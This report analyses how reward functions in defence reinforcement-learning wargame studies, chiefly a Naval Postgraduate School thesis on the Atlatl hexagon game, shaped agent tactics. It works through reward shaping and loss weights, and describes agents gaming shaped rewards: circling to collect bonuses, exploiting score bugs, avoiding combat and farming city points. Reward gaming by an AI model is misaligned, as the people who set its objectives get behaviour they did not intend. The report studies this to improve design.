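# Reward functions in defence reinforcement-learning studies before 2022, and the behaviour they produced

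## Rewards, scores and missions in combat simulations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high total of points. The designer writes a reward function, a formula that converts events in a simulation into points. Before 2022, military laboratories, defence schools and contractors used the method to train agents for simulated battles, rewarding them for destroying enemy units, holding ground, avoiding losses or getting into a good firing position, among other things. The agent has no other information about the goal of the battle, so the reward function largely determines how it fights.

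*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) lists several American attempts to automate military planning before reinforcement learning. In the late 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme that continually re-optimised aircraft routes during an air battle, and the Army paid for a planner that expanded a battle sketch into a detailed schedule. In the early 2000s a DARPA project used game-solving algorithms to anticipate enemy plans. All of these needed a rigid description of the problem, and adding a new weapon or tactic required long, expensive rework by hand. Reinforcement learning promised to replace most of that labour with simulated experience, although people still wrote the reward function by hand.

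This report covers published studies carried out by or for defence bodies before 2022, using ground, air and naval simulations. The simulations range from a small hexagon-based wargame at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, to brigade attacks and fighter duels. Published work is only part of what was done. *Learning from Noisy and Delayed Rewards* (Alt, 2012), a dissertation from the same school, is stamped as approved for public release, which implies a review that other work may have failed or never sought. Outsiders cannot tell how much work went unpublished, so the share of successes among published studies is a poor guide to how often reinforcement learning worked.

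### The learning loop and the return

At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state *s*. In a battle, this typically includes the positions, strength and ammunition of the units visible to the agent. The agent chooses an action *a*, such as moving a platoon or firing a missile. The simulation then advances and returns a reward *r* and a new state. The rule that links states to actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The agent must also occasionally try actions that do not look best, because otherwise the algorithm would have no data on the rewards they produce.

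What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come with later ones marked down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 100 that arrives a hundred steps later has a present value of about 37 if γ is 0.99, but less than 0.01 if γ is 0.9. At the lower setting, rewards that far off have practically no effect on the tactics the agent learns.

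The agent maximises the *expected* return, which is the average over chance outcomes, and chance matters a good deal in combat. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, a Leiden dissertation on computer-controlled aircraft for air combat training, describes how an agent may manoeuvre into an excellent position, fire a missile and miss. It then receives no reward, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy away from nearly optimal behaviour. A lucky long-range hit shifts it towards poor behaviour, and these effects average out only over many repetitions.

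The designer must also decide when to reward the agent, from only at the end of the battle to at every step. Toubman's simplest function gives a single reward at the end, 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. This matches the designer's goal of winning, but one number must then rate every choice made in the fight. Rewards at every step help the agent connect its actions with their consequences, but they require the designer to assign values to unfinished battles. Toubman calls rating such intermediate situations in air combat a long-standing problem without a straightforward solution.

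Alt tried both timings in COMBATXXI, a simulation that the US Army and Marine Corps use to analyse future equipment. In one test, a unit chose between two routes and received a reward, based on travel time, only at the final waypoint. It learned to take the shorter route. In the other test, the unit chose a movement formation for each leg and received its reward at the next waypoint, for picking the formation that Alt wanted where buildings were numerous. It learned to pick that formation, but it did not discover a tactic, because the reward specified the method, whereas the route reward specified only a result.

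### Mission, game score and training reward

Each of these studies involves three descriptions of success, and authors often fail to distinguish them. The mission is what a commander orders, usually in words and with a stated purpose. The game score is the number the simulation uses to rate a battle. The training reward is what the agent receives while it learns.

The training reward, the game score and the mission can differ widely, as an invented battle shows. A Blue company of ten vehicles has orders to take a bridge, hold it at the end of the fight and keep at least six vehicles for the next day's advance. The game awards 10 points for each Red vehicle destroyed and 20 for holding the bridge at the end. To discourage losses and draw the agent towards the bridge, the designer of the training reward gives 5 points for each Red vehicle destroyed, subtracts 5 for each Blue vehicle lost, and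 adds 1 for every step on which Blue has a vehicle within a kilometre of the bridge. The battle lasts 60 steps, and the rewards are undiscounted.

| Plan | Red destroyed | Blue lost | Steps near bridge | Bridge held at end | Mission | Game score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 4 | 3 | 25 | yes | achieved | 60 | 30 |
| All-out assault | 9 | 8 | 20 | yes | failed | 110 | 25 |
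| Wait on a nearby hill | 2 | 0 | 55 | no | failed | 20 | 65 |

The commander would choose the deliberate attack. A player trying to maximise the game score would sacrifice the company in the assault. An agent trained on the reward would stay on the hill, and its learning curve would look excellent. No single term in the reward is foolish, and a designer could easily have written it in good faith.

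Goecks and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory recreated a brigade attack named TigerClaw in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. The mission required Blue to cross a wadi (a dry river valley), neutralise the Red force and control certain locations. StarCraft II's own score rates players by the resource value of their units and buildings, which has little to do with that mission, so the researchers replaced it with a new one: 10 points for crossing the wadi and minus 10 for retreating over it, 10 for each Red unit destroyed and minus 10 for each Blue unit lost. They used the new score both as the training reward and, along with Blue casualties, to compare the trained agent with a human player. The agent did slightly better than the human.

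That comparison deserves some caution because the agent was trained to maximise the same score used to compare it with the human, and the human played only ten battles. The casualty count is more informative, although Blue losses were also part of the reward. The researchers report that their agents would sacrifice units whenever this raised the total reward, which a human commander might not accept. They had included a penalty for losses to discourage this, but found it difficult to balance against the other terms.

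Toubman's simulated aircraft exist to train human pilots, and he notes that the most desirable behaviour may be whatever teaches the trainees most. His simplest reward, however, depends on beating the opponent. A simulated aircraft that is very hard to beat can still be poor for training, and a win-or-lose reward would not measure how well it teaches.

Alt used learning agents to examine the score in UrbanSim, a training game in which officers practise counterinsurgency over 15 turns and see a score after each. The game's makers wanted the score to favour doctrine. Alt described each strategy by which of three activities (clear, hold or build) filled each third of the game, and by what sort of actions it allowed, which gave 162 combinations. He ran each one 30 times, and some scored clearly better than others. He then used three learning algorithms, each with two methods of exploration, to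 search for the best strategy. None of the six resulting recommendations followed the familiar order of clear, hold, build, and neither did any of the six from a second round with a different exploration schedule.

This evidence is too weak to conclude that the UrbanSim score was wrong. The learners gave different recommendations, the scores were noisy, and with 27 possible orders, a dozen recommendations could easily miss any given one by chance. The procedure is still worth copying when designing a scoring rule, because an agent will search for loopholes more persistently than a human tester. Toubman cites an agent that Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained on the scores of Atari video games. In one game it found two bugs that gave unlimited points, one of which was previously unknown.

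### Why researchers shape rewards

A reward for mission success alone, the obvious alternative to misleading scores and step-by-step rewards, is hard to learn from in long battles because a random agent almost never wins one. If victory requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a beginner wins about one battle in a million. Until that happens, every policy it tries has a return of zero, so the learning algorithm has no information about which policies are better.

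AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from wins and losses alone because it played against itself, so it won about half its games even as a beginner. A novice agent facing a competent scripted opponent has far fewer wins to learn from.

Alt trained an agent to play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Clearing the whole board earned a large reward, but in most cases the agent never managed it. Even with small rewards for each dot, learning remained extremely slow until Alt replaced single moves with three ready-made strategies, such as fleeing or heading for the nearest food. Combat simulations run more slowly and take longer to play. Goecks and colleagues could simulate 12,800 battles a day on 35 processors, but even with a reward for every kill, their agents needed more than 40 million training steps, or about five days at that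 rate.

Designers usually address sparse rewards with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for progress to guide the agent towards a goal it would not have found by chance. However, the agent may learn to collect these rewards without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm found in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle, and rewarded for progress towards its destination, rode in circles and collected the reward repeatedly. Toubman describes a robot hand that earned its intermediate reward by grasping a block in a way that made it impossible to stack. The hand had learned a locally optimal policy, one that small changes cannot improve although a better policy exists.

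### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns to every state *s* a fixed number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. On each move from *s* to the next state *s'*, the agent then receives, on top of the original reward, the amount

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a later robotics study, contrasts potential-based shaping with direct shaping. Potential-based shaping rewards increases in the potential function Φ and penalises decreases, while direct shaping adds the current value of Φ to the reward at every step.

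The difference appears even in an example with two states, where a unit is either outside or inside a zone. On each step it may stay or move, and from inside it may also attack the objective, which earns a reward of 30 and ends the battle. The discount factor is 0.9. To encourage the unit to enter the zone, the designer adds a bonus of 10 each time it does so.

Going in and attacking on the next step now returns 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. Going in and out forever gives a reward of 10 on every second step, for a return of 10 + 8.1 + 6.56 + …, or about 52.6. So the best policy is to walk back and forth across the boundary and never attack. The reward for attacking would have to exceed 47.4 to change this. Giving a reward of 10 for every step spent inside doesn't help either, because the unit can then stay there without attacking and get a return of 100.

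In the potential-based version, if Φ is 10 inside the zone and 0 outside it and after the battle, entering gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Leaving one step later gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth −9 when discounted to the moment of entry, so the round trip adds up to zero.

| Policy, starting outside | No shaping | Bonus of 10 for entering | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, then attack | 27 | 37 | 27 |
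| Enter and stay | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Go in and out for ever | 0 | 52.6 | 0 |

The general proof is this cancellation carried through a whole battle. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along any sequence of states:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term, so these cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on the agent's starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change. The potential must be zero once the battle is over, as in the example. Otherwise a remainder is left that depends on when and where the battle ended, and the agent can increase its return by influencing that outcome.

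The guarantee preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is poorly chosen. If a potential is added to the training reward in the bridge battle, the company will still wait on its hill, though it may learn to do so sooner. A learner with limited time may also never reach the best policy. According to course notes from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, though it cannot change which policy is optimal. The notes also include the converse of the theorem, that for any shaping reward without the potential form, some task exists in which it does damage. It need not do damage in every task, so a plain bonus may still work for a designer with a particular battle in mind.

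Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, an agent that receives potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent that receives none but starts with the potential Φ added to its initial estimates of what actions are worth. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit depends on how those initial estimates compare with the potential and with the external rewards, and that adding a constant to Φ can speed learning. The constant does not change the designer's preferences among states, but with γ = 0.9 a constant of 10 lowers the reward by one point at every step, enough to change what an untrained agent tries next.

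The same arithmetic can be used to check a published reward quickly. An agent can normally earn points for destroying a unit only once, because the unit stays destroyed, but it can cross a line on the map repeatedly. TigerClaw gave 10 points for crossing the wadi and deducted 10 for going back. With an illustrative γ of 0.99, a Blue force on the far bank that retreats and immediately crosses again loses 10 points and regains 9.9 after discounting. Without the deduction, it would have gained points each time it crossed again.

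## Rewarding kills and charging for losses

An agent can't easily collect the same reward twice for attrition, the wearing down of enemy strength. The designer must still decide how heavily to penalise the agent's own losses, and the size of that penalty can determine whether the agent fights at all.

*Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021), a master's thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, gives enough detail to trace the penalty for losses from the combat rules to the agents' behaviour. Cannon and Goericke trained agents in eight scenarios and, for most of them, reported the average training reward and average game score at regular intervals. The two often did not rise together.

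### Combat in Atlatl

Atlatl is a two-player wargame, played on a map of hexagons, that the school's MOVES Institute developed for training agents. Each unit represents a regiment and normally starts with 100 points of strength. On its turn a unit may move or fire, and only artillery can fire beyond the neighbouring hexagon. A battle lasts 20 turns unless one side loses all its units first. In nearly all the scenarios only Blue learned. Red followed a script, and in the most common script it stood still and fired at any Blue unit that came next to it, choosing at random if there were several.

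Combat follows a deterministic Lanchester model. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, proposed during the First World War that a force inflicts losses in proportion to its own strength. Atlatl applies the idea to each shot:

damage = attacker's strength × firepower × terrain factor × 0.5

Firepower depends on the types of the two units, and the terrain factor halves the damage to infantry in rough or built-up ground. The same shot always does the same damage. In the thesis's basic scenarios both factors are 1, so a fresh unit does 50 points of damage and a unit at half strength does 25. Once a unit's strength falls below 50, Atlatl removes it as unfit to fight and counts its remaining strength as lost.

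These rules favour a defender who stands still, because an attacker spends its turn moving next to the enemy, which then fires first. The agents mainly had to learn to arrive together. When one Blue unit attacks one Red unit, Red's first shot cuts Blue to 50 points, Blue replies with 25 points of damage, and Red's second shot destroys Blue. When two Blue units arrive in the same turn, they lose only 50 points between them, then deal 75 points of damage, which is enough to remove Red.

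### The loss exchange rate

Atlatl's game score adds 1 for every point of strength that Red loses and subtracts 2 for every point that Blue loses. In some scenarios a city hexagon adds or subtracts points as well. Leaving cities aside, if R is Red's loss, B is Blue's loss and w is the weight on Blue's losses, then

score = R − wB

The weight w is the loss exchange rate, the number of points of enemy loss that offset one point of own loss. An agent that stays out of range scores zero, so an attack is worth making only if R exceeds w times B. The next table applies three weights to battles fought under Atlatl's rules.

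| Blue's plan | Red loss | Blue loss | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of range | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One unit attacks one Red unit | 25 | 100 | 25 | −75 | −175 |
| Two units attack one Red unit together | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Two units attack two Red units in succession (average) | 200 | 137.5 | 200 | 62.5 | −75 |

When the weight on losses is 0, every attack earns points, even the hopeless one. Losses still reduce the agent's score indirectly, because dead units do no damage, and the joint attack earns four times as much as the lone one. When the weight is 1, the lone attack loses points and the joint attacks gain them, which is roughly what an instructor would want.

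At Atlatl's own weight of 2, the joint attack on one Red unit scores the same as doing nothing. Blue's loss also comes a turn before Red's, so any discount factor below 1 makes doing nothing the better choice. Against two Red units, a perfectly executed attack scores an average of 75 points less than doing nothing. Blue could do clearly better than that by attacking only if the Red script retreated when two units came next to it. A well-coordinated Blue force could destroy that opponent without loss and score 100.

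Cannon and Goericke say the double penalty for losses helps to represent the superiority of the defence, since Atlatl's structure gives Red an advantage. This justification is weak because the combat results already reflect that advantage. Red fires first, which increases Blue's losses, and doubling the penalty for those losses counts the advantage twice. If the aim had been to make scores comparable between attacker and defender, the attacker's losses should have been penalised less. Later in the thesis, they call the two values arbitrary.

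They also report that agents trained with negative rewards preferred to avoid Red altogether instead of learning what they call the optimal behaviour. The table suggests that avoiding combat against two Red units was the optimal behaviour under the score, so an agent that found it had learned correctly. The optimal scores that the thesis lists for this battle, −50 and −100, are the best a force can get if it fights to the finish.

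A lower weight would have corrected this. The attack on two Red units breaks even at a weight of about 1.45, so any weight between 0.25 and 1.45 makes both joint attacks profitable and the lone attack unprofitable. TigerClaw, with equal points for Red and Blue units, had a weight of 1. But a lower weight changes only which policy is best. An agent that has not yet learned to bring two units up together makes mostly lone attacks, which lose 75 points each even at a weight of 1, and it may stop attacking before it finds the joint attack.

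When both sides learn from one score, a heavier penalty for one side's losses is also a larger reward for the other side's kills. In a later scenario, Cannon and Goericke trained Red agents on the reversed values, 2 points for Blue's losses and minus 1 for Red's own. Red could then lose almost twice as much strength as it destroyed and still have a positive score. Two of the first three Red agents nevertheless settled on a hexagon of rough ground and never attacked. The Blue agent they faced often behaved erratically in situations it had not seen in training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the weights.

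### Ignoring the bad turns

For training, Cannon and Goericke replaced the score with a reward derived from it:

- if the score for the turn is above zero, reward = score for the turn × (Blue units alive ÷ Blue units at the start);
- otherwise the reward is zero.

They call the resulting sum the "total discounted reward", where "discounted" refers to the share of surviving units, not the discount factor γ.

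In the worked examples, Red's fire and Blue's fire count separately, so a Red volley never cancels the reward for Blue's next one. A lone attack now earns 25 points for the single shot the unit fires before it is destroyed. This works as a way of getting an untrained agent to fight, because no action can earn less than zero and any damage to Red earns something.

The drawback is that the reward no longer includes an explicit penalty for losses. Damage that leaves a Blue unit on the map does not directly reduce the reward, and matters only because a weakened unit hits less hard and is closer to removal. Losing a unit reduces only the rewards still to come, so a loss after the last turn on which Blue earns a reward has no effect on the total.

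The penalty for losing a unit also depends on how many units Blue started with. If 100 points of Red strength remain to be destroyed, losing one of two Blue units halves the reward for destroying them, a reduction of 50. Losing one of twelve reduces it by about 8. An agent trained with this reward therefore has less reason to protect each regiment as its army grows, although nothing in the military problem calls for that. The game score deducts 200 for the loss of a full-strength unit, whatever the size of the army.

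In one scenario, three Blue units fought two Red units, one of which was weakened. The best attack used two units against the stronger Red unit and one against the weaker. From some starting positions, the trained agents coordinated badly, and one Blue unit ended the battle with 50 points of strength when it could have kept 100. Each point of strength was worth two points of game score, so the mistake lowered the score by 100. The training reward stayed at its maximum of 175, so the learning algorithm had no direct signal to correct the mistake.

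In the first of the eight scenarios, which pitted two Blue units against one Red, Cannon and Goericke set the multiplier to Blue's remaining strength divided by its starting strength. The joint attack then earned 100 × 150/200 = 75, and every point of damage reduced later rewards. The other seven scenarios used a coarser multiplier that counted whole units.

### Two against two

With two units on each side, the unit count ranks the outcomes in the wrong order. Red's units stand still and fire back. Blue's best attack begins with both units moving next to the first Red unit. The Red unit fires, and the Blue units fire back and destroy it. Blue has lost 50 points and Red 100, so the game score is zero. The training reward is 100 because both Blue units are alive, one undamaged and the other down to 50 points.

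Both then step next to the second Red unit, which picks one of them at random.

If Red fires at the damaged unit, that unit dies. Blue's undamaged unit does 50 points of damage, takes 25, and destroys Red with its next shot. Blue earns half of the remaining 100 points because only half its units were alive at the time. The battle ends with one Blue unit at 75 health.

If Red fires at the fresh unit, Blue has two units at 50. Together they do 50 points of damage and receive all 50 points as reward because both are alive. Red's next shot removes one of them. The survivor finishes Red and receives half of the last 50 points. The battle ends with one Blue unit at 50.

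| | Red fires at the damaged unit | Red fires at the fresh unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red strength lost | 200 | 200 |
| Blue strength lost | 125 | 150 |
| Game score | −50 | −100 |
| Training reward, counting units | 150 | 175 |
| The same reward, counting strength | 118.75 | 112.5 |

The second outcome is worse for Blue because Red's losses are the same and Blue has less strength left. It earns the higher reward because the second Blue unit was destroyed later, after Blue had earned more of the points. The last row applies the multiplier from the first scenario, which counts strength instead of units, to this battle. This calculation is not in the thesis. It gives the first outcome the higher reward, so the reversal in this battle comes from counting units.

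Cannon and Goericke's table gives the second score as −100, but their text once gives it as −75. The table is right. Red chooses each target about half the time, so the average should be about midway between the two scores. That would be −75 for scores of −50 and −100, or −62.5 for scores of −50 and −75. Five agents, each tested in 100 battles, averaged between −70.5 and −77.5, which fits the table.

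Once both Blue units are next to Red, a random draw decides which of them Red hits. No Blue policy in this attack can influence the draw, so the results are not evidence that the agents learned to prefer the lower-scoring outcome. The flaw is that the reward ranks that outcome higher. One of the five agents averaged a reward of 160.25 and a score of −70.5, and another averaged 163.75 and −77.5. These figures exactly match 41 and 55 lower-scoring outcomes per 100 battles. Anyone choosing between the two by training reward would pick the agent with the worse test results, even though the difference between them was entirely due to luck.

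A small change to the opponent could lead the agent to exploit the flaw. For example, if Red always fired at the Blue unit to its north, the agent could put its fresh unit there and collect 175 every time. It would then be giving up 25 points of strength for 25 points of reward. This would be a reward artifact, meaning behaviour explained by the way points are awarded and not by the military problem. An observer might well mistake it for a doctrine of spreading damage across units.

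### Reward and score during training

The learning curves from the same battle show one agent's reward rising as its game score fell. After 100,000 training steps, the agent averaged a reward of 99.75 and a score of −4, which are consistent with destroying one Red unit and then leaving the other alone. By the end of training it had learned to destroy both, and its averages were 159.25 and −76. Whether this is progress depends on whether the mission required destroying the second Red unit, and the thesis assumes that it did.

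In between, the same agent fought the second engagement badly for more than a million steps. At 1.8 million steps, its reward was about 148 and its game score was −164. At 1.9 million, it had mastered the attack, with a reward of 161.5 and a score of −74.75. The score had improved by 89 points but the reward by only 13, so the learning algorithm had only a weak signal to learn from during the plateau.

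The largest scenario set twelve Blue units against six Red ones for 30 turns. After 50,000 steps, an agent using the standard map inputs averaged a reward of 26 and a score of −759. After 3 million steps, its reward had risen to 368 and its score had dropped to −1,330. Red's possession of a city accounts for part of both deficits, but probably for less than half of the −1,330, because other agents scored −480 or −600 at some checkpoints where they earned no reward. Most of the rest must come from Blue's losses, and each lost regiment reduced the agent's later rewards by a twelfth.

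In one comparison between two very different results, the agent with the higher reward also had the higher score. This agent, which used a simpler type of neural network, destroyed the whole Red force and had a reward of 785 and a score of −203 after 7 million steps. The other agent, which used the thesis's standard network, had a reward of 221 and a score of −1,602. Cannon and Goericke trained only one agent of each kind and rightly draw no conclusion about the networks.

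### The first unit spent, the second kept

One battle in the thesis looks like a deliberate sacrifice. Two Blue units faced one Red unit on a map divided by a barrier with two passages. The map also had rough ground and a city that earned points for whichever side held it. Red moved in a random direction on 40 per cent of its turns until a Blue unit came next to it, then stood and fired. When Red blocked the way south, the trained Blue agent sent its first unit to do as much damage as possible. Red destroyed that unit, and the second Blue unit then finished Red off and took the city.

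This would be a reckless trade if the reward favoured it and a commander would have refused it. Going roughly by Atlatl's arithmetic, the first unit on open ground would do 25 points of damage before Red removed it, and the second would lose another 37.5 points while doing the remaining 75. The exchange would therefore earn a positive training reward of 25 + 75/2 = 62.5, even though its game score would be 100 − 2 × 137.5 = −175.

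However, the agent earned much more reward from holding the city than from fighting. At the end of training it averaged a reward of 591 per battle. Destroying the only Red unit could account for at most 100 of that, and almost all the rest came from holding the city. Losing the first unit halved the reward from the city for the remainder of the battle, so the sacrifice lost the agent a lot of reward.

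The same agent also preserved its units when the terrain allowed. When Red stood beside a hexagon of rough ground, Blue attacked from there and then replaced the damaged unit with a fresh one. Rough ground halves the damage to infantry, so a unit can fire from it and survive long enough to be relieved. In the open, an attacker that stays to fire at a fresh Red unit is destroyed by the next shot. If the passage was on open ground and had room for only one attacker at a time, Blue could not relieve the first unit and had to lose it to attack.

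Blue could instead have waited for Red to wander off, which had a 78 per cent probability of happening within three turns. Waiting three turns would have forfeited three turns of city points, whereas the sacrifice halved all the city points that followed. If Red's move cleared the way, waiting would have been better if Blue stood to hold the city for more than six turns. Blue might also have been able to use the barrier's other passage. On these rough figures, the sacrifice looks more like a local optimum than a trade that the reward encouraged. The thesis did not test an alternative from the same position, so the move may still have been the best available.

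Whether a commander would have accepted the loss depends on orders that the scenario does not contain. Atlatl removes a regiment when it falls below half strength, so removal means severe losses but not annihilation. Commanders have accepted losses that heavy to make a crossing. A score made of attrition and city points cannot specify when such losses are acceptable. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), a paper from Airbus and the German armed forces, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues later tried to supply that kind of guidance through natural language as well as through the reward.

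### Strikes and air defence

In some battles it makes sense to give a side's own losses no weight. Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, trained a policy to distribute hypersonic weapons among targets to maximise the total value of the targets destroyed. The policy came close to the results of a conventional optimisation method and needed about a thousandth of the computing time. A hypersonic weapon is used up whether it hits or not, so there is no surviving force to protect. Enemy interception still matters, because an intercepted weapon destroys nothing. A pure kill reward therefore matches the objective when a fixed stock of weapons is already committed to the strike, but it would not if unused weapons could be saved for later.

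*Alpha C2* (Fu, Fan and colleagues, 2020) presented an air-defence commander meant to make decisions independently of humans and to be more agile and stable than they are. Because no officer can overrule a bad decision, the reward function for such a system must set in advance the relative weights of attackers shot down, defended sites lost and missiles fired.

A later study, *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, bases the agent's return only on damage to protected zones, calculated from each drone's explosive power and the zone's strategic value. The agent receives no separate reward for shooting down a drone.

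In a hypothetical case, a battery has two interceptors left. Two light drones are heading for an empty field, and a heavy one, which takes both interceptors to stop, is heading for a fuel depot. A reward per kill favours shooting down the two light drones and letting the heavy one hit the depot, whereas a reward based on damage favours stopping the heavy one.

Under the damage-only reward, two policies that protect the zones equally well earn the same return even if one fires twice as many missiles, so in a single engagement the agent has no reason to save ammunition. In *An Intelligent Algorithm for Solving Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, a study from the Chinese air force's engineering university with Fu as corresponding author, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) claim that their method uses weapons more efficiently and wins more often. A designer who cares about both has to include a penalty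 for each missile fired. That penalty needs the same check as Atlatl's weight of 2, because the best policy is to hold fire if the penalty for a missile exceeds the damage it can be expected to prevent.

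## Rewarding ground held

Holding a hexagon can earn an agent points every turn, whereas a kill earns them only once. The value a designer assigns to ground therefore determines how many turns of occupation are worth as much as winning a fight. Cannon and Goericke varied that value in their wargame, Atlatl, and kept the rest of the battle the same.

### One city at three prices

Two full-strength Blue units faced one Red unit on a map with a single city hexagon in the southwest. Red followed the usual script of standing still and firing back. At the end of each turn, a side scored the city's value only if it had a unit there. Training used the thesis's usual reward, which excludes turns with a negative score and multiplies the rest by the share of Blue units still alive. Cannon and Goericke trained five agents for each city value (0, 20 and 60 points a turn), each for 2 million steps.

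When holding the city earned 0 points per turn, all five agents moved both units next to Red on the same turn, destroyed it and then stayed where they were. When it earned 60 points per turn, all five walked past Red, left it untouched and entered the city on turn 11. They collected 60 points on each of the ten remaining turns, for a total of 600.

At 20 points the best plan is to fight first and then occupy the city. Both Blue units step next to Red, which shoots one of them at random. If Red hits the right-hand unit, both stay until Red is destroyed, and the left-hand unit then walks to the city, arriving on turn 15. If Red hits the left-hand unit, that unit leaves for the city at once and arrives on turn 13, because the undamaged right-hand unit can destroy Red alone. Three of the five agents learned this plan and averaged about 240 points. The other two ended at 180 and, according to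 the thesis, ignored Red and went straight for the city.

### Where the best plan changes

The thesis does not calculate the price at which an agent should stop fighting, but its arrival turns are enough to work it out. If *v* is the value of the city per turn, the training rewards are:

- straight to the city: 10v
- fight first, left-hand unit hit: 100 + 8v
- fight first, right-hand unit hit: 100 + 6v

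Fighting earns the agent 100 points once, but takes up two or four turns it could have spent in the city. Fighting and staying earn the same if holding the city is worth 100 ÷ 2 = 50 points a turn in the first case, or 100 ÷ 4 = 25 in the second. The agent has to approach Red before it knows which unit Red will hit. If the two cases are equally likely, fighting takes up three turns on average, so staying in the city becomes the better choice above about 33 points a turn.

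| City value per turn | Straight to the city | Fight first (left hit / right hit) | Fight first, average | What the five agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 | all fought |
| 20 | 200 | 260 / 220 | 240 | three fought, two ended at 180 |
| 33.3 | 333 | 367 / 300 | 333 | not tried |
| 60 | 600 | 580 / 460 | 520 | all went straight to the city |

The same division works for any reward of this kind. The agent will skip a task if the reward per turn of occupation is greater than the task's one-off reward divided by the number of turns of occupation lost to it. Discounting hardly changes this threshold here, because the fight and the lost turns in the city fall within a few turns of each other.

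Rewards of 20 and 60 points a turn are well below and well above 33, the point at which the better plan changes, so most of the agents learned the plan with the higher average score. The experiment provides little evidence about rewards close to 33. At 30 points a turn, the two plans would score 300 and 310 on average, and a learning algorithm could easily settle on either.

Some figures in the thesis need correcting. It states that at 60 points a turn, fighting first could have earned at most 340 points, 160 less than the best plan. But the best plan earned 600, which is 260 more than 340, and the arrival turns imply that fighting first would have earned 460 or 580. The slower version of the fight would earn 340 at 40 points a turn. The thesis gives 40 as the third city value in one place and in the heading above the training record of the 600-point runs, but ten awards that add up to 600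 must be 60 each. The table of final results also appears to swap the labels for reward and game score in the rows for the 20-point agents. The training record has them the other way round, and only that order fits the formulas.

The learning worked correctly at 60 points. Whether the result counts as objective farming depends on what the city represented. If the orders were to seize the city quickly and hold it, the agents carried them out. If the city was only a reason to push Red off the map, they neglected the mission because the city's point value rewarded them for doing so. Cannon and Goericke present this value as a convenient control that lets a designer represent cities of varying importance and get a different behaviour for each.

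The control works this neatly partly because Red never moves. Once Blue is in the city, nobody can retake it, so each turn of occupation is certain to earn the reward. If a surviving Red unit instead had a 10 per cent chance after each turn of retaking the city for good, a plan to occupy it for ten turns would earn the per-turn reward about 6.5 times on average. Fighting first would earn it seven times on average, with no risk of losing the city because Red would be gone, and would add 100 points. Fighting would then be the better plan whatever the size of the per-turn reward. An agent that leaves an enemy regiment intact behind it may have learned only that this enemy never counter-attacks.

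### The two agents that ended at 180

With the city valued at 20, a Blue force that walks past Red unharmed and enters the city on turn 11 should get both a reward and a game score of 200. The two agents had a reward of 180 and a game score of 80. The 100-point gap means that Blue lost 50 points of strength, which is the damage from one shot by a fresh Red unit.

Two different battles would produce these numbers. In one, Blue marches past Red, takes fire on the way and spends nine turns in the city. In the other, Blue destroys Red with a joint attack and then holds the city for only the last four turns, which gives a reward of 180 (100 + 80) and a score of 80 (100 − 100 + 80). The thesis describes the first. After 100,000 steps, however, one of these agents had an average reward of about 99 and a score of about −4, which is what a joint attack earns when no unit enters the city afterwards.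 With further training, that agent may have kept the joint attack and learned to move into the city after it.

On either reading, the agents had failed to find both a clean march to the city, which would have scored 200, and a well-timed fight, which would have scored 240. They were in a local optimum, so what they did was not the behaviour the reward function scored highest.

Cannon and Goericke attribute this to a lack of exploration. Their learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), draws each action at random using the probabilities in the current policy. As the policy puts more probability on fewer actions, the algorithm tries fewer alternatives. They report that every agent was at or near its highest reward early in training, and that after 200,000 steps these two agents explored too little to find anything better.

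That is plausible, but the thesis did not test it by training further agents with more exploration. One of the two agents was also still improving late in training, with its reward rising from about 159 to 178 between 1.3 and 1.4 million steps, although its game score stayed at 80. Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. With two failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

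### The same plans under the game score

The thesis uses "optimal" to mean optimal under the training reward. Atlatl's game score, with its double penalty for Blue's losses, ranks the plans differently:

- straight to the city, unharmed: 10v
- fight first, both units stay until Red is destroyed: 100 − 100 + 6v = 6v
- fight first, left-hand unit hit and leaving early: 100 − 150 + 8v = 8v − 50

Of these, going straight to the city scores highest whenever holding the city is worth more than zero points. The joint attack scores zero and only delays the occupation. The three agents that learned the approved plan with the city worth 20 points had average game scores of about 115, while an unharmed march to the city would have scored 200. Measuring success by game score would therefore penalise the three successful agents for fighting at all.

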